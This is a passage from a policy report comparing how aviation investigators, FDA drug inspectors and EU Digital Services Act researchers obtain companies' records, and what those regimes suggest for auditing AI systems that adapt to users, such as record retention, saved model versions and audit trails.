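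Two days later the NTSB announced its response in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party but could no longer see the information the investigation produced. It would have to attend the August hearing under subpoena and could not question other participants. The NTSB also said it would give details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating whether Boeing had kept to an earlier settlement. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) adds that the NTSB warned Boeing it might lose its party status if it broke the rules again.

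The NTSB has no power to impose fines. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests that it kept Boeing as a party because it needed the expertise of Boeing's staff. If so, the NTSB could not use its heaviest penalty, removing Boeing as a party, without damaging its own investigation. It could still stop sharing information with Boeing while demanding Boeing's records by subpoena. Losing access to the evidence hurts a company that expects lawsuits.

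The NTSB's independence also helped. In its final report, the board blamed Boeing's training and oversight and also named the FAA's poor inspection of Boeing as a contributing cause. An agency that also regulated Boeing might have been slower to reach that conclusion.

### Learning from ordinary flights

Accidents are now too rare for airlines to find every danger by studying them. In *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (FOQA) programmes, an airline collects digital data from its everyday flights and looks for events such as an unusually steep descent near the ground. It changes its training or procedures, then checks later flights to see whether the change worked. No US rule requires airlines to do this.

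The FAA began a trial in 1995, and pilots and airlines soon said they would not continue unless the FAA promised by regulation not to use the data against them. Congress told the FAA to propose such a regulation, and the agency published it as 14 CFR 13.401, with its reasons, in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

To qualify, the airline must have an FAA-approved plan for collecting the data and correcting the problems it finds. It must tell the FAA about each correction and send it aggregate data from many flights, such as the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet for one type of aircraft at each airport. The FAA does not receive data from individual flights. In return, the FAA may not use the data in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

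One airline's flight data may not reveal a hazard that every airline faces at a particular airport, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines airlines' data with pilots' reports, air traffic records, weather and other sources. Companies' data go to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA. According to the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), by the US transport department's inspector general, MITRE calculates the combined results and must keep the data confidential. It holds the airlines' data in de-identified form, without details that would show whose they are. Since 2010 an airline has been able to compare its own record with the combined figures without seeing any one competitor's data.

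Participation has grown a great deal. The FAA knew of 12 airlines with FOQA programmes in 2001, and the Flight Safety Foundation counted 20 in 2008. ASIAS began with seven airlines. By 2019 its participants included 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators and five manufacturers, according to the business aviation trade association (NBAA, 2019). ASIAS now reports more than 220 operators, including helicopter and private aviation operators. The legal protection may have encouraged this growth, but cheaper recording equipment probably helped too, and the first 12 airlines had started before the regulation existed.

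At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways, 16L and 16R, were setting off one another's collision-avoidance alarms. ASIAS supplied analysis to a team from the FAA and the industry assessing the risk of a mid-air collision. In 2022 the FAA adopted a new approach to runway 16R, angled three degrees from the old one, which keeps the aircraft further apart for longer. The effort took about ten years, but it began without a collision to prompt it.

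ASIAS cannot account for all the improvement in US airline safety. It began in autumn 2007, and the government and industry team that set safety goals for airlines reported that year that the rate of fatal accidents had already fallen by 83 per cent. Particular changes, like the one at Denver, are a better guide to its contribution.

### The limits on use

Pilots have reason to fear both kinds of record. A voice recorder captures private conversation as well as errors, and an airline's database may show that one captain often lands too fast. Several sets of rules therefore limit how people may use the records. One is Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

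| Rule | Protection | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13, paragraph 5.12 | The investigating state may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records for purposes other than investigation | A designated authority may decide that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations |
| US law on cockpit recordings | The NTSB may not publish the sound; it publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript | A judge may give parties to a lawsuit restricted access if they need it for a fair trial |
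| FAA operating rules | The FAA may not use the voice recording to fine a pilot or act against a licence | The rules do not bind employers or prosecutors |
| 14 CFR Part 193 | The FAA may not publish safety information that companies volunteer and that it has designated as protected | The FAA may release it to correct a continuing danger or to support a criminal case |
| EU Regulation 996/2010 | Authorities may use cockpit recordings and statements only for the safety investigation | A court or other competent authority may weigh the benefit of release against the harm, as under Annex 13 |
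| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Employers may not penalise staff for occurrences they report, and states generally may not prosecute unintended breaches they learn of only through a report | Wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk |

The FAA order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure*, amended in 2022, applies Part 193 to FOQA data. European airlines must analyse flight data from their larger aircraft, but EU rules require the programmes to be non-punitive. Even when recorders are installed by order, airlines still need pilots to explain why they did what the recorders show.

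The US regulation on FOQA withdraws protection for criminal or deliberate acts. The EU regulation on reporting also withdraws it for extreme carelessness, even if the pilot meant no harm. Under Annex 13 and Regulation 996/2010, an authority weighs one public interest against another rather than applying a definition of forbidden conduct, so a pilot cannot know in advance what it will decide.

When the FAA proposed 25-hour voice recorders, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared that investigators would hear earlier, unrelated flights, and others feared that crews would censor themselves and so communicate less well in an emergency. A pilots' union complained that some countries already used cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. The FAA replied that it is banned from using the recordings to impose penalties, whatever their length, and that the need for evidence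 outweighed the concerns.

The FAA also admitted that it has no control over a recording once it has returned the recorder to the airline. It wrote that pilots who worry about this should raise it with the airline, which offers little reassurance to those whose main fear is their employer.

### Does protection shield wrongdoing?

Before the FAA published its proposal on FOQA, AVweb reported that the agency's lawyers were asking whether it could lawfully ignore evidence of a violation. The data might show, for instance, that an airliner was unfit to fly or that its pilot was unqualified. A regulator that promised not to act in such a case would seem to be neglecting its duty to passengers.

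In its first proposal, in July 2000, the FAA offered a compromise. It would not use the data to punish anyone but could use it to force an airline to correct a problem. Airlines and unions objected strongly, and the FAA dropped this power from the final rule.

The FAA responded to the objection by saying that the data protect passengers only if somebody collects them, and that the promise covers only the data. If FOQA statistics show a worrying trend at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and take enforcement action over what they find, and the airline cannot claim immunity for participating in the program.

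This arrangement works well for ordinary mistakes, which make up most of what such programmes look for, but less well for deliberate misconduct. The FAA receives only aggregate data, so it will seldom discover that a particular captain deliberately broke a rule, and the exception is of little use unless the airline or a colleague comes forward. If an airline refuses to correct a known danger, the FAA can withdraw its approval of the programme, but the airline then loses protection only for data it collects afterwards. Such protection makes sense alongside inspections and independent accident investigations, because on its own it would leave the regulator too dependent on the airlines' good faith.

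### A recorder for AI systems

Several researchers have proposed flight recorders for machines that make decisions. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should continuously record what they sense, what they do and their relevant internal states, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues considered activity logs for software agents and identifiers that show which agent took an action. They also warned that collecting so much information could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

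The European Union's AI Act turns part of this idea into law for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. If a provider's investigation of a serious incident would alter the system in a way that might affect a later study of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first.

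Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses on the Act's list.

These duties fit neither of the two invented cases well. The Act lists the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of insurance claims. Nor does it list a general-purpose assistant that talks to a woman about her savings. Even if the duties did apply, keeping logs for six months might not be enough. A regulator that received the brother's complaint in mid-December might find logs only from mid-June, although the assistant had been taking notes about his sister since April. Routine retraining might also overwrite the weights of the insurer's agent the weekend after an incident. The Act's rule against altering a system concerns the provider's investigation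 and does not clearly prevent such retraining.

A flight data recorder records a standard list of measurements from one aircraft and does not affect how it flies. An assistant's adapted state, by contrast, has no standard form, may include weights that serve thousands of customers at once, and helps determine what the assistant does next. An investigator would therefore need the woman's notes as they stood on the day of the advice, as well as a log of the answers.

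For the same reason, investigators could not "pull the circuit breaker", as they can to stop the recorder on a parked aircraft. That leaves the aircraft unchanged, but freezing the assistant's memory would change a service the woman uses every day. The developer should instead make a dated copy of the memory and leave the assistant running. The insurer could likewise copy each week's weights before retraining.

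Pooling data as airlines do would also be harder. The record of a steep descent is still informative after MITRE has removed the airline and the flight number. Removing everything personal from the woman's notes might also remove most of what caused the assistant's mistake. Developers could still share counts of incidents by type, but so few companies make the leading models that competitors could often guess whose figures had changed.

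Aviation's experience with overwritten recordings transfers more easily. US rules name specific events that an airline must report immediately, such as landing on a taxiway, so staff do not have to decide whether each one is serious enough. An insurance supervisor could likewise list events, such as a formal complaint or a sudden rise in refused claims, after which a firm must save its agent's current state. It should base the retention period on how long such problems take to come to light, which may be many months for refused claims. Alaska Airlines lost its recording even though its manual told the pilots what to do, so the duty to save a copy should fall on the tuning service as well as the insurer, and saving should be automatic wherever possible.

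## What can a drug inspector demand?

An inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and most food, can read a factory's original records, copy them and use them as evidence against the company. By contrast, airlines that share routine flight data send the FAA only combined figures, and the FAA promises not to punish anyone over them.

### From the factory gate to the import alert

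The FDA inspects drug factories for three main reasons, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It may check a factory before approving a new drug, look into a specific problem such as a complaint, or carry out routine surveillance. For routine visits, the FDA ranks more than 4,000 factories by risk and does not inspect all of them in any one year.

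Suppose a factory in India makes blood-pressure tablets for the US market and is due for inspection. Two investigators arrive, perhaps without warning. They show their credentials and give the person in charge a Form 482, the written notice of inspection that the law requires. They do not have to suspect the factory of anything. Over the next week or so, they watch the production lines, question staff and take photographs. They may choose one batch of tablets and trace it back through the raw materials, each machine's cleaning log, the laboratory tests and the signature that released it for sale. They can copy these records and take samples, leaving a receipt for the samples.

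If the investigators see problems, they list them on a Form 483 and discuss the form with the company's managers before they leave. For example, they might note that laboratory staff repeated a failed test without finding out why it had failed. The form records the investigators' own observations, not the FDA's final decision. If the company replies within 15 working days, the FDA will normally consider the reply before it decides what to do.

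The FDA may then do nothing more, leave the company to correct the problems voluntarily, or take official action. Official action often starts with a warning letter, which the FDA publishes. The FDA can also delay approval of any new drug that the factory is due to make. For a foreign factory, it can issue an import alert, which allows officials at the US border to detain the company's products without testing them. If the tablets sell mainly in the United States, an import alert could cost the company more than a large fine.

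### What the law leaves out

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, gives the FDA its power to inspect. Officials may enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner. In a factory that makes prescription drugs, they may examine everything that bears on whether the drugs break the law, including records, processes and controls. The section also exempts some subjects, partly or wholly, from inspection.

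| Subject | What inspectors may see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and prices | Nothing | Financial and pricing data |
| Sales | Where the company shipped its products | Other sales data |
| Staff | The qualifications of technical and professional staff | Other personnel data |
| Research | Data on new drugs and certain other products that FDA rules make open to reporting and inspection | Other research data |

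These limits mostly follow from the purpose of the visit, since an inspector can find out whether a tablet is contaminated without knowing its price. A company may black out excluded information in a document before handing it over. It may not withhold a manufacturing process on the grounds that it is secret, but separate trade secret laws restrict what the FDA can do with the information afterwards.

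### Refusing the inspector makes the drug illegal

Refusing an inspection is an offence in the United States, but US officials cannot force entry to a factory in India. Congress strengthened their powers in 2012 by adding section 501(j) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a factory's owner or staff delay, deny or limit an inspection, or refuse to let inspectors in, the law treats the drugs made there as adulterated. In 2017 Congress extended the rule to medical devices.

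An adulterated drug is illegal to sell in the United States, and the FDA can stop it at the border. To treat a drug as adulterated, the FDA normally needs evidence of a problem with the drug or with how the company made it. Under section 501(j), a drug also counts as adulterated if the company obstructs an inspection, so a company cannot protect a bad factory by keeping inspectors out.

It would be unfair to treat every awkward moment as obstruction, so Congress told the FDA to explain what counts. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples, which are not legally binding. Some are blatant, such as sending the staff home and telling the investigator that the factory isn't producing anything. Others are more passive, such as leaving the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time, or not answering the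 telephone when people are plainly at work inside.

The FDA may treat a company as limiting an inspection if the company deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that the investigator cannot sort or search it. The same applies if the company identifies an electronic record as the original but does not supply an electronic copy.

The FDA lets a company delay or restrict part of an inspection if it has a reasonable explanation. For example, the company can require an investigator to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, or take longer to produce records that need translating. The company and the FDA may disagree about what is reasonable, but the company has to give its reason at the time, and it may be unable to sell its drugs if the FDA rejects that reason.

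Some companies still withhold records. *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, from the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that would not supply records. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes another warning letter, to a Brazilian company that did not respond to a request.

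### Why inspectors want the original data

Many drug tests use chromatography, in which an instrument separates a dissolved tablet into its ingredients and records each one as a peak on a graph. The area under a peak shows how much of that substance the tablet contains. If the limit for an impurity is 0.2 per cent and the first test gives 0.26, an analyst could repeat the test until it gives 0.19 and leave out the earlier attempts. The analyst could also redraw the line beneath the peak to make the area smaller. Either way, the printed report shows a single passing result.

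The instrument's computer should have kept all the attempts. It should also have an *audit trail*, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each result, and when. An inspector can compare the tests on the instrument with those in the report, count them, and ask about any missing from the report. The inspector will also want to know whether staff can switch off the audit trail and whether they share a password, because the log can't show which of them made a change if they do. Inspectors call this subject *data integrity*, meaning that records are complete, consistent and accurate.

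The best-known case of false drug records involves Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers. In 2004 its head of research asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data the company had sent to regulators around the world. Thakur's team compared the applications with the records behind them and concluded that Ranbaxy had invented results for many products. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA, at first under a false name.

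FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in early 2006, and the agency sent a warning letter that June. In September 2008 it blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second factory, at Dewas. The inspections found problems with stability tests, which measure whether a drug keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date, for example by testing samples from one batch after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months later than it reported. It had run others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. It had also kept samples in a refrigerator, although the approved tests called for warmer conditions. A table of results sent to the FDA would have looked normal, and the false dates came to light only when someone compared it with the laboratory's own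 records.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million of this $500 million under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

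The problem continued after the penalties. In January 2014, FDA inspectors found that staff at another Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa, were retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results, without reporting the failures.

The case supports the demand for original records, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors will find fraud by themselves. Thakur had told the FDA what to look for, and almost eight years passed between the first letter and the guilty plea.

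### Reading patients' own records

A drug company must also prove that its product works, usually through clinical trials in which doctors give the drug to patients. The doctors copy each patient's results onto standard forms, and the company combines these for the FDA. Mistakes or fraud can enter when the forms are filled in, and the company's statisticians may not see them.

FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals and clinics. They compare the results reported for a patient with that patient's chart, laboratory reports and signed consent form. They check that the patient existed, qualified for the trial and took the drug, and that the doctor reported any side effects. Under section 704, a site must let inspectors copy these records and must give them access to any electronic system that holds the records.

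In 2002, for example, inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other doctor. They found evidence that she had fabricated data, and a court later sentenced her to 57 months in prison. The trial had roughly 24,000 participants, so her patients would have been hard to pick out in the overall results.

FDA rules give patients in a trial some privacy. The company normally receives each patient's results under a code number, while the doctor keeps the list that links codes to names. The FDA's regulation on drug trials lets the doctor withhold names from an inspector unless particular patients' records need closer study, or there is reason to believe that the records do not represent real cases or real results. Another regulation requires the consent form to warn patients that the FDA may inspect their records. The FDA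 must remove names and other identifying details before it releases any such record to the public.

The protection has limits. An inspector who reads a hospital chart may see the patient's name even when the doctor doesn't have to reveal it, and a court can sometimes order the FDA to disclose what it holds. But officials have used this arrangement for decades to check companies' claims against private medical records. It is the closest precedent in banking, aviation or medicines for letting regulators read the conversations and memories of an AI system's users.

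If the developer of the woman's assistant claimed that it hardly ever encouraged reckless investments, an official could check the claim against what the assistant had told a sample of users, identified only by code numbers. The official would ask for a name only if a record looked false. However, the assistant's notes on the woman's job, family and savings could identify her without her name, whereas a blood pressure reading reveals little about who a patient is. Patients also sign a consent form before a trial begins, and she has agreed to nothing similar. Whether the constitution would allow officials to read her records without her consent is a separate question.

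### Inspecting from a distance

When the pandemic stopped most FDA inspections in March 2020, the agency began to examine factories remotely, and it still does. FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) distinguishes compulsory requests for records from voluntary examinations, which may use live video or screen sharing.

To make a compulsory request, the FDA sends a drug maker a Form 4003 that describes the records it wants and explains why it wants them before an inspection or instead of one. The company usually has 15 calendar days to answer, or 30 if the records need translating. The FDA can ask for read-only access to a database, so that officials can search it themselves but not change it. Refusing may break the law and may also count as limiting an inspection under section 501(j). A company can turn down a live video tour without penalty, although the FDA may then send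 inspectors or take longer to approve a drug.

The FDA does not count a remote assessment as an inspection and issues neither a Form 482 nor a Form 483. It may still give the company a written list of problems and use what it learns to support a warning letter. Over video, FDA staff can see only what the person holding the camera points it at. The GAO found that the FDA used remote assessments less once travel resumed and planned to keep them mainly for more targeted purposes.

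The FDA and European regulators have agreed that each can use the other's inspection reports instead of visiting the same factory again. Since 2020 the FDA has also accepted European inspections of factories outside Europe, for example in India and China. This saves travel, but it works only because the regulators have examined one another's methods and apply similar manufacturing rules.

### Arriving without warning

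The FDA has long inspected most US drug factories without notice, while foreign ones usually got advance notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives practical reasons for this, including visas, travel and the need to have the right records and people available. But foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' notice, and RAPS reports the GAO's concern that this hides what a factory is like on an ordinary day. In that time, a company can repair equipment, coach its staff and tidy up its records.

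In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China, and on 6 May 2025 it said it would expand them to more foreign factories. It also said that inspectors had found serious problems abroad more than twice as often as in the United States, even though the foreign factories had advance warning. This suggests that factories don't manage to hide every problem when they are warned. It does not prove that foreign factories are twice as bad, because the FDA chooses many of its targets by risk.

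The FDA (2026) reported that the share of inspections that were unannounced had risen from 47 to 87 per cent at its India office and from 19 to 61 per cent at its China office. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* also reports more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries than in the previous year.

Surprise inspections deter companies only if they expect them, and the FDA is short of staff. In the 2023 fiscal year it made 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections of drug makers, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019. If the FDA spread these inspections evenly over about 4,200 factories, it would visit each one roughly once every four years. Its list of factories has since grown to 4,619, of which 41 per cent are in the United States, according to RAPS. Inspections rose again in 2024 but stayed well below pre-pandemic levels, according to FDA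 Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

Vacancies among FDA drug inspectors grew from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in 2023, then fell to 51 in the first part of the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO figures that RAPS reports. Inspectors leave because of constant travel, pay, workload and poor training, and the GAO estimates that a new inspector may need two to three years to be fully trained. In March 2026 the FDA had about 200 drug inspectors and planned to add 45, RAPS reports, and it was still not making routine visits every two years.

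The FDA is also testing one-day inspections. Perrone (2026), in *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections*, quotes former officials who doubt that these can replace traditional inspections, since documenting a serious problem can take a week or more. Shorter inspections may also make problems easier to hide, because a company would only have to keep inspectors busy for a day.

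### What would work for an adapted AI system?

The demand for original records also works well for adapted AI systems. An insurance supervisor who wanted to know why the claims agent was refusing more people should ask for the logs the agent produced as it made each decision, and for the saved weights of each weekly version. A monthly report of refusal rates would not be enough. The supervisor should also see every test the insurer ran on a new version, including failed tests. AI models often give different answers to the same question, so a company could run its safety tests five times and report only the best score, much as a laboratory could retest a bad tablet. The supervisor could find the other four runs in an audit trail that the company's staff cannot edit.

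Inspectors can check original records only if the company has kept them. US rules require drug manufacturers to keep most batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, whereas Anthropic may delete old versions of an agent's memory after 30 days. A similar rule could require the insurer to keep each weekly version until customers can no longer challenge decisions made with it.

Surprise inspections should be easier for AI than for medicines, because officials may not need to travel. The supervisor could require the insurer, with an hour's notice, to copy the agent as it stands at a specified time. The insurer would then have little time to replace it with an older, more generous version. Officials would still need someone to explain the copy, so they might have to question staff over the following days.

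A penalty for refusal could work too. If the insurer withheld the records of one version, or handed over logs with columns missing, the supervisor could treat that version as unfit to decide claims without first proving that the agent had wronged anybody. The rule would need exceptions for honest difficulties, such as weights that only the base model's maker holds, but these should not cover records that the insurer could have saved and chose not to.

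These powers depend on the regulator's control of access to the market. A drug company generally needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and the application names the factories that will make it, so the company has a strong reason to let inspectors in. The insurer needs a licence to sell insurance, which gives its supervisor some of the same leverage. Most AI developers do not need anyone's approval to release an assistant or to let it learn from its users. Medical devices that contain AI are an exception, and the FDA can approve some later changes to their software in advance.

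Section 704's exclusion of research data would also work badly in a law for AI. A drug company can usually separate the laboratory where it looks for new drugs from the factory where it makes approved ones. But Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions every few hours, so its research and manufacturing are the same activity. A developer could describe almost any training record as research, so lawmakers would have to specify which records inspectors may see.

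The biggest gap is the lack of a written standard. FDA inspectors compare a factory with detailed rules on *good manufacturing practice*, which cover cleaning equipment, testing each batch, investigating failures and other matters. When they write on a Form 483 that nobody investigated a failed test, the company knows which rule they mean. No comparable rules set out how to retrain a claims agent every weekend or how an assistant should summarise a user's life. An official could start by checking whether a company follows its own procedures, for instance whether Cursor holds back a new version when a test result is markedly worse. But a careless company might have very few procedures, so it would pass easily.

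## How do researchers get platform data under the Digital Services Act?

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, lets outside researchers, as well as public authorities, obtain data that a company has never published. Bank supervisors, accident investigators and drug inspectors, by contrast, all work for public authorities.

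The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules against them. By September 2026 it had designated 28 services as "very large". Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies behind them are not American. They include the Chinese shopping site Temu and the travel site Booking.com.

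Companies that run these services must assess every year the *systemic risks* the services create, and take steps to reduce them. The term covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and people's health. No written standard describes a safe social network, so the Act relies partly on researchers to find out which risks are real and whether the companies' remedies work.

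### Who can ask for what

Article 40 of the Act gives different people different rights to data.

| Who asks | What they can get | Purpose | Who decides on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission or the national regulator | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work | Enforcing the Act | The regulator itself |
| A vetted researcher | Non-public data for one project | Research on systemic risks in the EU, or on measures against them | The national regulator where the company has its EU base |
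| Other qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit bodies | Data already open to the public on the service | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The company, under the Commission's supervision |

A *vetted researcher* is someone whom a national regulator, the *Digital Services Coordinator*, has approved under Article 40(4) to receive non-public platform data for one project. Each EU country has its own coordinator. Many technology companies have their EU base in Dublin, so Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of the work. When it published *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list.

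The Commission can also do more than request data. Its officials can enter a company's premises with outside experts, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms. While monitoring a company, the Commission can order it to give access to its databases and algorithms and to keep documents. In January 2025, it ordered the social network X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. This kind of order would suit an adapted deployment well because it covers records of changes the company has not yet made.

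The UK's Online Safety Act allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the company's systems and algorithms operate. Ofcom can also order the company to carry out a test or demonstration and watch it. Meta, TikTok and X have resisted a more ordinary demand. In February 2026 Ofcom asked them for figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. All three challenged Ofcom in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

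### From catalogue to reasoned request

Suppose a psychologist at a French university suspects that a video app recommends increasingly extreme dieting videos to teenagers who watch one. The app's owner has its EU base in Dublin. The psychologist can watch the app's public videos, but only the company knows which ones it recommended to whom.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed procedure for getting such data under Article 40(4). Every very large service must publish a *data catalogue* that describes the data it holds, how it organises them and how it suggests giving researchers access. The catalogue should cover data on the risks that the company has itself identified. It does not have to be complete, and researchers may request data that it does not list.

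Without a data catalogue, an outside researcher has to guess what data a company stores. The first catalogues have not removed much of this guesswork. Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS called them "underdeveloped and highly superficial" in a September talk, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

The psychologist applies through an online portal run by the Commission. She can send the application directly to the Irish coordinator, which makes the decision, or to the French one, which makes a first assessment and passes it on to the Irish one. She must show that she belongs to a research organisation and has no commercial interest in the project, and disclose who pays for it. She must also explain why she needs these data for this period, how she will keep them safe, and what her legal basis is under data-protection law.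 She must promise to publish her results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

The regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request:

- users' profiles, their networks of contacts, and what each user saw and reacted to
- data about recommendations, including data the company uses to personalise them
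- data on how the company targets and prices advertising
- results of tests on new features, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different groups of users
- information on how the company moderates content, including changelogs (dated lists of changes to a system) and archives of moderated posts
- prices, quantities and features of goods sold through the service

Our psychologist would probably want a sample of teenagers' viewing histories, the data that determined their recommendations, and any A/B tests the company had run on a gentler version of the algorithm.

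The examples are only illustrative, and neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), Annabell argues that this gap helps platforms, which tend to take the word to mean ready-made, anonymous sets of numbers. A researcher who wants the written guidelines that moderators follow, or the instructions given to an AI system, may face a dispute over whether these count as data.

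The Irish coordinator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the company a *reasoned request*, the formal demand for the data. If it needs longer, it must explain why and set a new date. The request sets the start date, end date and conditions of access. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what data others have obtained.

### Looking without taking away

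The coordinator sets the access conditions for each request. It can have the company send the data to the psychologist, which might be acceptable for totals by age group. For individual viewing histories, it may require a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system where approved people analyse data without taking it away. The company or an outside organisation may run this system.

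The operator must give each researcher a separate login and show them only the data that the request covers. It must record who did what and prevent unauthorised copying as far as it can. It must also supply enough computing power for the project, since a company could otherwise comply by putting the data on a machine too slow to analyse it.

The company must also provide the documents a researcher needs to understand the data, such as codebooks (which explain what each column means), changelogs and descriptions of the system's design. Without a codebook, the psychologist won't know whether a column called "score_7" measures a video's popularity or the chance that a teenager keeps watching. Unless the request says otherwise, the company cannot forbid standard analysis software or set its own deletion rules that hinder the research.

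This arrangement would help a developer of AI systems too. A researcher could study the stored memories of thousands of users without having a copy, and the developer would not have to send its methods to a university's computers.

### What if the company objects?

The company can ask the coordinator to change the request on two grounds: that it has no access to the data, or that handing them over would create a serious weakness in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

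Under the regulation's introductory part, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter security or confidentiality conditions. If the video app's owner calls its recommendation data a trade secret, for example, the coordinator can move the project into a secure processing environment instead of cancelling it. This rule is useful for AI because developers could plausibly claim that almost everything about how they train or personalise a model has commercial value.

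A company that has encrypted users' messages so that only the users can read them cannot hand over the text. When a company claims that it has no access or that the data do not exist, the coordinator must check whether it has good reasons for the claim and whether the problem is permanent or temporary. A developer of an AI assistant could therefore keep the assistant's memories from researchers by letting only the user hold the encryption key, or by never keeping old versions. Encryption would protect users' privacy, but not keeping old versions might only be convenient for the developer.

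If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part in mediation or change its decision because of it. The company can also go to court at any time.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides whether to send a request | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| The company asks for a change | 15 days |
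| The coordinator answers | 15 days |
| The company proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | At most 40 working days |

If both sides use all the time allowed, these steps take about 33 weeks, which is slow even for a social network. The insurer's claims agent, which changes weekly, would go through about 33 versions in that time.

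### No data after almost eleven months

By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and some were about AI features. A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had obtained access yet, but that regulators were getting closer to granting it.

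In June the Irish coordinator had still not issued a reasoned request, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Matheson. On 16 September, almost eleven months after the procedure began, Weller told the conference that the coordinators had not approved any application.

However, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies algorithms, was already using vetted-researcher access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. These are the summaries that Google places above its search results.

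But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only an application, which the organisation sent to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. It asked for data on how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Together with Weller's statement, this makes it very likely that AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet received any data. The organisation had first applied on 17 February 2024, the day the route was supposed to open, for data on how people used chatbots before the European Parliament elections. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later.

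One rejected application shows some of the difficulty. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not supply reliably, and for non-public data such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over the same election, so the link to a systemic risk looked strong.

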